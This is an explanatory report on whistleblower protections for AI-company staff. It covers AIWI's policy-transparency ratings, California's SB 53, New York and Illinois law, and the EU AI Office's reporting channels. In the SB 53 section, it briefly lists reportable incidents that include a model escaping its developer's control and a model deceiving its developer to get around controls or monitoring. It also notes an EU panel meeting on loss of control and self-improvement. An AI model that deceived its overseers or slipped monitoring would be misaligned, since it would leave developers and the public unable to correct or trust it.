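Outsiders can properly assess a whistleblowing policy only if they can read it. In July 2025, AIWI launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. It rates six companies on three levels of openness. At Level 0, a company discloses that it has a policy and may give a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including who can report, who investigates, how long each step takes and how to appeal. At Level 2, it publishes results, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation, how satisfied whistleblowers were and what share of them later left the company.

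Only OpenAI had published its policy when the campaign began. Anthropic partly followed in December, but Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. None of the six had reached Level 2, though a 2024 study that AIWI cites found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic had shared some information about the use of its channel with METR, which evaluates AI models, but only informally. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

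AIWI stresses that the ratings measure transparency, not quality. A company could rise to Level 1 by publishing a bad policy, and a company with good rules would stay at Level 0 if it kept them private. AIWI thinks it unlikely that the unpublished systems are better than OpenAI's. The institute's scores only partly support this, because they put Meta and xAI well below OpenAI but Google level with it.

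Outsiders would learn more from Level 2, but the figures would be hard to interpret. Three safety reports in a year at a company with 5,000 employees could mean that managers were resolving most concerns in conversation or that staff were afraid to use the channel. Outsiders would also need other evidence, such as an anonymous survey of whether employees trust the system.

### Evidence on whether internal channels work

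The largest study comes from outside AI. In 2020 Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. AIWI quotes them as finding that a higher volume of reports was associated with "fewer and lower amounts of government fines and material lawsuits", but does not say how strong the association was.

The study did not assign companies to have busy or quiet channels, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference. A well-run company may both earn its employees' trust and break fewer laws, so its channel could receive many reports without preventing any wrongdoing. But companies with more wrongdoing also have more to report, so higher report volumes should go with more fines. The study found that they went with fewer fines, so the channels may help more than the raw comparison suggests.

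Fines and lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company that learns of a problem early can fix it or use the warning to hide it from regulators. Either would reduce its fines, but only the fix reduces the harm to the public. Most internal reports at companies concern familiar matters such as harassment or fraud, where an investigator can compare what happened with a settled rule, but an employee who thinks a new model may be dangerous often has no such rule to cite.

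AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, a firm that sells whistleblowing software. Among companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third had uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. This shows that companies can discover a great deal through these channels, but those surveyed were reporting on their own systems and could count only the damage they had discovered.

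In its article on Anthropic, AIWI writes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. How much riskier internal reporting is depends on how many whistleblowers start that way. If 75% do, their risk of retaliation is about six times that of the others. If 90% do, it is about twice as high. The 75% figure comes from the SEC and describes whistleblowers who won awards, who may not be typical. An employer also has to know or suspect who reported before it can retaliate, and raising a concern with a manager reveals that.

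AIWI's interviews are the most direct evidence about AI companies. AIWI found that many current and former insiders did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may distrust their employers more than most. Still, no frontier developer has published figures that contradict these findings.

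### The argument over internal reporting

Companies have good reasons to want concerns raised internally. A manager can halt a training run the same day, whereas an official has to understand the report, establish that a law applies and ask the company for records. Colleagues can also quickly clear up misunderstandings, such as when a test that looks missing was run under another name. An official who doesn't know the company's systems could spend weeks finding that out.

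Protecting secrets is another reason for AI companies to handle concerns internally. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It said it would keep forbidding the latter, except for legally protected disclosures, partly because its technology is important to US national security. Disclosing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is the most dangerous because anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, support California's frontier AI law.

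This argument counts strongly against publishing technical material but only weakly against reporting confidentially to government, because the engineer in the test case can tell an official which evaluations her employer skipped, and when, without handing over the model's weights or explaining how it works.

Critics object that a channel serves whoever runs it. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's original channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company if the whistleblower later sued. The National Whistleblower Center, which generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, warns that company lawyers have no obligation to pass complaints to the government and must act in the company's interest. Its leader, Stephen Kohn, represented the OpenAI whistleblowers before the SEC and so has a professional interest in external reporting, but this account of the lawyers'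 duty is not controversial. Involving lawyers can also help a company keep records from a court, because attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. AIWI notes that OpenAI has not promised not to invoke the privilege over discussions of a report.

OpenAI answered part of this criticism in 2026 by giving Compliance the central role. AIWI counts this among the improvements that at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, but says it remains unclear how independent Compliance is from the legal department and executives. It also doubts that an employee could enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate beyond what the law already requires, because US technology companies usually employ people on terms that let either side end the job at any time. The law also leaves a gap, because the Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act's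 protection against retaliation does not cover someone who reports internally but not to the SEC.

An internal report is probably the engineer's fastest way to get the evaluations done, because her employer could start them within days. But if she gives her name, the company does nothing, and she later sends an authority an anonymous tip, she will be the obvious suspect. AIWI advises anyone with a high-stakes concern to consult an independent lawyer before raising it internally.

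## California's frontier AI law, SB 53

California made some of these voluntary practices compulsory with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks and give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

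### What a developer must publish and report

Under SB 53, a developer's legal duties depend on its size, and so do the violations its employees can report. According to AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins to train a model that will pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large. Other companies may have passed the computing threshold without announcing it.

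A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risks from internal use. The company chooses what to promise on each topic. An analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls this approach "very light-touch" because the law prescribes no safety standards. A developer can later drop a promise, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

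Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers don't need to publish a report for a model they use only internally, because the act counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party. Giving an evaluator access doesn't count as deployment either.

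A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of its risk assessments for internal use of its models, though it can propose another reasonable schedule. Business groups objected that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries.

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and imminent danger to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

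SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also prohibits a large developer from misleading anyone about whether it follows its safety framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. LawAI considers this ban valuable to whistleblowers because it protects, for the first time, employees who correct a company's claims about its safety framework, although they may do so only to the government, not in public.

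A large developer that breaks any of these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't risk this penalty.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

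- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere and from lawful federal government activity. LawAI points out that the definition also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large.

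Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents that a developer must report:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

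Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries. Unless the damage exceeded $1 billion, OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in this way.

If a developer discovers that a model already on the market could help someone build a bioweapon, it has no duty to report that discovery as an incident until harm follows. Ganz and AIWI founder Koch object in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that this leaves individual employees to warn the state, and they may lose their careers over it.

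### Two tiers of protection

Under California's general whistleblower statute, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a violation of law. She may take it to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The statute long predates SB 53, but it did little for AI safety when few safety laws applied to developers. Under SB 53, an employee can now report that her company ignored its framework, misled the public about it or failed to report an incident. LawAI notes that this also gives the company a reason to tell its staff when it has filed a report, because an employee who reasonably believes it missed a deadline can go to the state.

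Another tier of protection covers dangers that involve no violation of law, but only for "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A covered employee may report her employer's activities if she has reasonable cause to believe that they pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Neither tier expressly protects an employee who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

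SB 53 also leaves unclear who is a covered employee. It defines a critical safety incident twice, once for the companies' duties and once for whistleblowers. The whistleblower definition includes the theft of model weights that damages only property, which a company does not have to report. LawAI reasons that anyone who works on information security might therefore be covered, since protecting the weights is part of the job. On a narrow reading, only the safety team, or only those members who handle catastrophic risks, would qualify. Until a court settles the question, an engineer outside the safety team cannot know before reporting whether she is protected.

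Under SB 53, covered employees may report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that investigated the law, concluded that it does not protect employees who report before harm has occurred, but this seems to be a misreading. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm, but it determines who is a covered employee and what the company must report. It doesn't limit what a covered employee may report. Wiener told the outlet that he thought the protection applied "before or after" harm, and the text supports him.

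The threshold of 50 people is a more serious obstacle. LawAI observes that the wording seems to make a risk of 49 deaths too small to report. Suppose a covered employee has good reason to think that her company's model will help someone kill 49 people with a chemical weapon. The act counts deaths and serious injuries together, so two serious injuries would bring the total to 51 and meet the threshold. Such an attack would probably cause at least that many, so the threshold is a little less strict than the figure of 49 deaths suggests.

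Uncertainty about the size of a harm causes more trouble. An employee could report a 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, if 1% counts as a "material" risk. She couldn't report a near-certain accident with 40 casualties, even though the expected toll is higher (about 40, compared with 10). She also couldn't report a model that she expected to kill 400 people in ten separate incidents, because no single incident would be large enough. She needs only reasonable cause, not proof, but Tracy Rosenberg of the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy complained to the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would still need "a crystal ball" to estimate the damage.

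### The internal channel

A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any actions it has taken in response. Updating an anonymous reporter requires something like a two-way inbox. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

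SB 53 goes further than some companies' own rules. When a covered employee's report meets the statutory test, the law sets a deadline for updating the employee and requires that the concern reach the board. OpenAI's procedure for AI safety concerns sets no deadline for an update and lets the company decide whether a concern reaches the board.

The word "reasonable" leaves companies considerable freedom. LawAI warns that a company could let its lawyers, or an executive whom a report might accuse, run the channel. A company may also restrict the channel to covered employees, which makes an anonymous reporter easier to identify, and the act does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the reporter. It is uncertain whether other employees will get access.

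The act also sets a lower standard for using the channel than for protection from retaliation. A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but she can sue for retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. Suppose a tester sees a colleague delete a folder of test results and sincerely concludes that the company is hiding a dangerous capability, though the folder's name shows that it held duplicates. She may use the channel because her suspicion is honest, but if the company identifies and demotes her, she may have no claim under SB 53 because the suspicion was poorly founded.

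### A report to the attorney general

A covered employee can report to the attorney general through an existing whistleblower hotline. The office refers calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. LawAI and Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) both criticise SB 53 for failing to guarantee confidentiality to people who report externally. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that the hotline statute already requires officials to keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review. SB 53 adds no guarantee for later stages.

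The attorney general may pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The employee's confidentiality is not on that list, although it limits what the office may include in its annual summary. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request.

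If the developer has broken a law, the attorney general can investigate, demand documents and sue for penalties. SB 53 can also protect an employee who reports a catastrophic risk when the developer has broken no law, but LawAI finds that the attorney general's office has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases. The office could forward the report to the federal government, but no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

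The office also needs people who can understand a technical report. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent was either "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not say how many people responded. They add that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters about a new programme to build the office's own AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

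### A report to the Office of Emergency Services

Developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The act requires a report to include the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. An outsider might know the date and the damage but would rarely know whether a model had deceived its developer.

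The office must review incident reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public, so it can set a member of the public's report aside without assessing it. It can forward reports to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or another state agency. Officials may redact what companies call trade secrets even from the versions they share with legislators and the governor (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies involved.

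The office has no clear power to order a company to change anything, and it cannot sue for penalties. Ganz and Koch hope it will specify in detail what developers must assess, so that companies rather than whistleblowers have to identify risks. The statute offers only modest support for that hope. It tells the office to create a way to submit summaries and lets each developer propose its own schedule.

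A covered employee has to choose the recipient carefully, because the Office of Emergency Services is not among those to whom she may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. She could report a violation of law to the office under the general statute, since it is a government agency, but the portal has no category for a developer violating its own framework.

### Remedies for retaliation

SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to win a retaliation case. She first has to show that her report probably contributed to the employer's action against her, though it need not have been the main reason. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if she had never reported. It might succeed if it dismissed her whole team because it had cancelled their project, but probably not if it dismissed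 only her, soon after a good performance review. LawAI concludes that the burden of proof shifts in a similar way when employees outside the covered group report a violation of SB 53.

Before trial, a court must issue an appropriate temporary injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. It must also consider whether the employer's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. For someone whose equity vests monthly, getting her job back quickly may matter more than winning damages three years later. The employer can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

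The general statute also forbids punishing an employee because the employer *believes* she reported something. An employer trying to identify an anonymous reporter will sometimes pick the wrong person, who could also sue under this provision. SB 53's own section on covered employees has no such wording and refers only to retaliation "for disclosing".

California's Labor Commissioner can fine a developer up to $10,000 per violation for retaliating against a whistleblower, while a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. In fines alone, dismissing an employee who reports such a violation can therefore cost a hundredth as much as the violation itself. Neither fine would trouble a company with $500 million in annual revenue much, since it takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes and $1 million about every 17 and a half hours.

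The employee's own lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, though it is unclear how much she could win. LawAI expects her to be entitled to damages, and the court can order the employer to pay her legal fees. Luskin objects that SB 53 does not explicitly provide for back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and that it allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. Luskin adds that California's courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, without having to meet SB 53's thresholds.

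The act also forbids frontier developers to use contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports. It would not have stopped OpenAI's old exit agreements from banning criticism of the company in the press. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the act does not address taking back equity. An employee could argue in court that losing equity because of a report is retaliation, but the argument might not succeed.

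### How the protections became narrower

SB 53 was broader until shortly before it passed. An earlier analysis by the California Legislature describes a version in which any employee could report that a developer's activities posed a "critical risk". Lawmakers replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, less than a month before Newsom signed the bill. They removed contractors, let only covered employees report dangers that broke no law, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the new text.

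It is hard to tell who asked for each change. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press for its article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the discussions. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office declined to say who proposed the edits.

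The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the state should not rewrite whistleblower law for a single industry. They preferred existing law because it protects reports of illegal conduct, which gives employers and employees a fairly clear line. Researchers who experiment with new technology often disagree about what is risky, and the trade groups thought "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective to settle those disagreements. The objection to vague wording is fair, though limiting protection to covered employees added another vague term.

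Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protection unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets. LawAI also sees an advantage in limiting protection to people responsible for safety, since they are likely to make better-informed reports.

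The argument about trade secrets is weak here, because SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company. The reasonable-cause standard already denies protection to poorly founded reports, which weakens the case for a limit on numbers to spare a small office from sorting through hundreds of them. A job description is also a poor guide to who will see a problem. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster may notice that a model has been running for weeks without a safety test, even though she isn't responsible for safety.

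The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover safety hazards even when no law is broken. Those industries also have trade secrets and engineers who disagree about risk. LawAI adds that the EU's whistleblower directive protects relatives. SB 53 does not, although both partners in many San Francisco Bay Area couples work in AI, and one partner's employer could retaliate against the other.

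Lawmakers could instead have protected anyone who reports that a company broke its own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued against relying on that standard alone, because it would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Suppose one company promises to test every model for bioweapon risks before anyone uses it internally, another promises to test "where appropriate", and both skip the same test. If the law protects only reports of broken policies, an employee of the first company can report the omission but an employee of the second probably cannot, so a company that wants fewer whistleblowers has a reason to promise less.

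SB 53 gives companies some incentive to write weak frameworks. For most employees, what counts as a violation depends heavily on what their employer's framework says, so a stricter framework exposes the company to more reports and more penalties. The act limits this incentive by requiring companies to cover ten topics and to justify material changes publicly. Covered employees can also report a catastrophic risk regardless of what the framework says.

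### The test case in California

In California, the engineer in the test case can report the skipped evaluations as a violation of law, because the act requires her employer to comply with its own framework. She doesn't have to be a covered employee or show that the model is dangerous. If the company has publicly claimed to follow its framework, she may also be able to report that claim as misleading.

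The company could argue that the framework allowed it to postpone the evaluations. She would still be protected if she had reasonable cause to believe otherwise, even if a court later accepted the company's reading. She should therefore keep a note of the passage she relied on and avoid taking confidential files that she may have no right to copy.

The attorney general is the natural recipient because that office can sue over the framework. The Office of Emergency Services is a poor choice because no critical safety incident has happened. If she also wants to warn that the model could cause a catastrophe, that claim will be harder to support without the evaluations, which might have supplied the evidence she needs.

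She would have much less protection at a frontier developer with revenue of less than $500 million. SB 53 does not require such a company to publish or follow a framework, so skipping the evaluations would not break a commitment that the act enforces. She would be protected only if she were a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk existed, or if the company had violated some other law.

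As a contractor, she would probably have no protection from retaliation, but she could still send the attorney general a tip. Federal trade secret immunity might protect her from a lawsuit over what she disclosed, though it would not restore a lost contract.

If she worked for an outside evaluator, she would face a similar problem. Ganz and Koch warn that developers can use non-disclosure agreements to stop evaluators from escalating concerns, and say that lawmakers cut protection for evaluators at the last minute. The trade-secret immunity could again help if she reported confidentially to an official.

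### Use and enforcement up to December 2026

Reports made through SB 53's routes are confidential, so the public cannot see how often anyone has used them. The first annual summaries from both offices are due from January 2027. They will give an incomplete count of whistleblowing, because the attorney general has to include reports from covered employees but not those that other staff make under the general statute.

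Most of the visible activity has concerned OpenAI. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, and served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. His office also invited anyone with information about this or similar incidents to contact it through its website (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The invitation covered cybersecurity "risks" as well as incidents, so an insider could respond before any harm had happened. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

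In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). SB 53's ban on misleading statements could support part of such a claim, but so could California's older consumer protection laws. The investigation began after an attack that Hugging Face itself had disclosed, so it is not an example of a whistleblower revealing a hidden risk.

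By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 or retaliation case under its whistleblower section appears to have become public. No result had been announced for the watchdog complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could override it.

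### New York and Illinois

An earlier version of New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, had its own protections for employees and contractors. The San Francisco Public Press reports that New York will instead rely on its general whistleblower law. That law is broader than California's, and LawAI notes that it covers a serious danger to even one person.

An employee in Illinois who reports a danger to the public can likewise rely on the state's general law for protection, and doesn't need SB 315, the state's frontier AI measure. The table compares what each state allows people to report when the employer has broken no law.

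| State | Who may report | Danger that the law covers | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Covered employees | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage | Reasonable cause |
| New York | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief |
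| Illinois | Employees | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Good faith |

An employee who expected a model to kill 49 people could report it in New York or Illinois without having to estimate how many others it would injure. But employees usually cannot choose which state's law protects them. California's rules cover people whose employment contracts fall under California law, and most of the largest American developers are based in the state.

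## The European AI Office's tools for reports and complaints

On 24 November 2025, about five weeks before most of California's law took effect, the European Union opened a reporting channel for people who work in AI. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first of its kind in the world, though AIWI had advised on the channel's policies. The channel belongs to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. These models can perform a wide range of tasks and include those that frontier developers sell.

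### Who may use which route

The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, the AI Act's term for a company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. These people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can submit reports in any official EU language and attach documents. One insider at a frontier company told AIWI that a dedicated channel would let staff feel certain that sharing information through it was "authorized and appropriate".

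The tool accepts reports of more than breaches of the AI Act. AIWI quotes an invitation to report "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Experts may therefore read an insider's report about a danger that breaks no law, but the law may not protect her for making it.

A complaints tool is open to any person or organisation that gives a name and contact details. It covers AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) but not the models inside them. The European Commission tells people not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of model providers. Those duties include evaluating the most advanced models, reducing their risks and reporting serious incidents. An independent researcher who suspects that a developer has neglected these duties can write to the AI Office, but has no formal right to complain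 through this tool.

Companies that build products on another provider's model have the right to lodge a complaint under Article 89(2) of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and sign the form. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint and later plans to drop them, it must first let the company give its views, a right that whistleblowers don't have.

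| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Models, AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and other harmful practices | Yes |
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build on another provider's model | The duties of model providers in Articles 53 to 55 | No |

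### The scientific panel's alerts

The AI Office also takes warnings from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It may also send one if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for the "systemic risk" category, which carries the strictest duties. The panel doesn't have to show that anyone has broken a rule, so an alert can cover a danger that wasn't foreseen when the Act was written.

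A simple majority of the members must support an alert, according to *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* on Springlex, a site that reproduces EU legislation. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it, and requires the Office to either decide to use its powers or close the alert.

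It could be risky for an insider to take her concern straight to a panel member she knows and trusts. The EU's whistleblower rules protect reports to EU bodies, but a court might see a conversation with one academic as a private disclosure. The member would also have to persuade at least 30 colleagues, so many people would see the insider's account.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission says the topics included how well people can monitor models and whether AI systems might improve themselves, but it doesn't mention an alert.

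### From an anonymous report to a fine

An employee could use the whistleblower tool to report that her company poorly protects the weights of a model it sells in the EU. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the directive for potential whistleblowers, give inadequate cybersecurity as an example of a breach of Article 55 of the AI Act. Three designated staff members at the AI Office receive all reports, according to AIWI. Pingen writes that they confirm receipt within seven working days and say within fourteen whether the office is competent to handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the office should tell the employee what it has done.

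If the AI Office takes the report seriously, it can start with an informal exchange with the company, which the Act calls a structured dialogue, or go directly to a request for information. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) sets out the power to demand the documents the Act requires the company to write, plus anything else needed to judge whether the company complies. A precise tip is most valuable at this stage, because the office can ask for a named security audit instead of everything the company has written about security.

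Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force in August, explains how. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the same access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the integrity of the test and may also protect the whistleblower, since a log of what the evaluators looked at first could reveal what she reported.

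The Commission can next request measures from the provider under Article 93. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) lists three kinds: steps to comply with the provider's duties, steps to reduce a risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and an apparent breach of the Act, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping the model off the market.

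Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Its requests for information restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a former employee's report may still be useful long after she has left.

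### What the developer can see

Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The company then receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. The Commission also shows the full file to a limited number of the company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass the contents on to their client. Under the 2026 regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for the proceedings agrees to this access.

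The company's outside lawyers might therefore read a document that a whistleblower attaches to her report. They could perhaps work out who had access to it, even though they aren't allowed to tell the company. In exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold a document if the likely harm to the person who supplied it outweighs its importance to the company's defence. The AI Office has also promised not to share identifying information with third parties without the whistleblower's consent, but the regulation doesn't explain how this promise fits with access to the Commission's case file.

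Officials can reduce the risk by using her document only as a lead. If they ask the developer for the same document under Article 91, they can base their findings on the company's own copy. They would still need to protect the original report.

On its pages about the tools, the Commission doesn't state how many reports it has received or mention any action that began with one. It sent information requests in August 2026, but the summer's main incidents were already public by then. Member states must give the Commission annual figures on reports to their national authorities, if they hold those figures centrally. That duty doesn't cover the AI Office's own tool, so outsiders can't tell whether insiders are using it.

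### What the Whistleblower Directive protects

The AI Act relies on an older law, the EU's Whistleblower Directive, to protect people who report infringements of the Act from retaliation. The provision that applies the directive to these reports, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, took effect on 2 August 2026. The directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law, and national courts enforce them.

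*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* protects a much wider group than California's law. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone who works under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also covers people who have left and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. Protection extends to colleagues, relatives and those who help someone report, and to companies that the whistleblower owns or works for.

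A whistleblower qualifies for protection if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that the directive covered it. She keeps that protection even if she turns out to be wrong, though member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information. Someone who reported anonymously gets the same protection if her employer later identifies her.

She also has an easier case to prove than in California. She has to show only that she made a report and suffered a detriment, such as dismissal, a bad reference or the loss of a contract, and doesn't have to link the two. The court then presumes that the employer retaliated, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds.

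The directive also overrides many contracts. A whistleblower isn't liable for breaking a non-disclosure agreement or revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She also isn't liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. No agreement can waive these rights, including an agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration, so a release like the one OpenAI used until 2024 could not have removed them.

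Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. National authorities have the same deadlines, but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. A whistleblower can report to an authority without telling her employer first.

She can go public with legal protection in a few situations:

- She has reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
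- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would be unlikely to fix the breach, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

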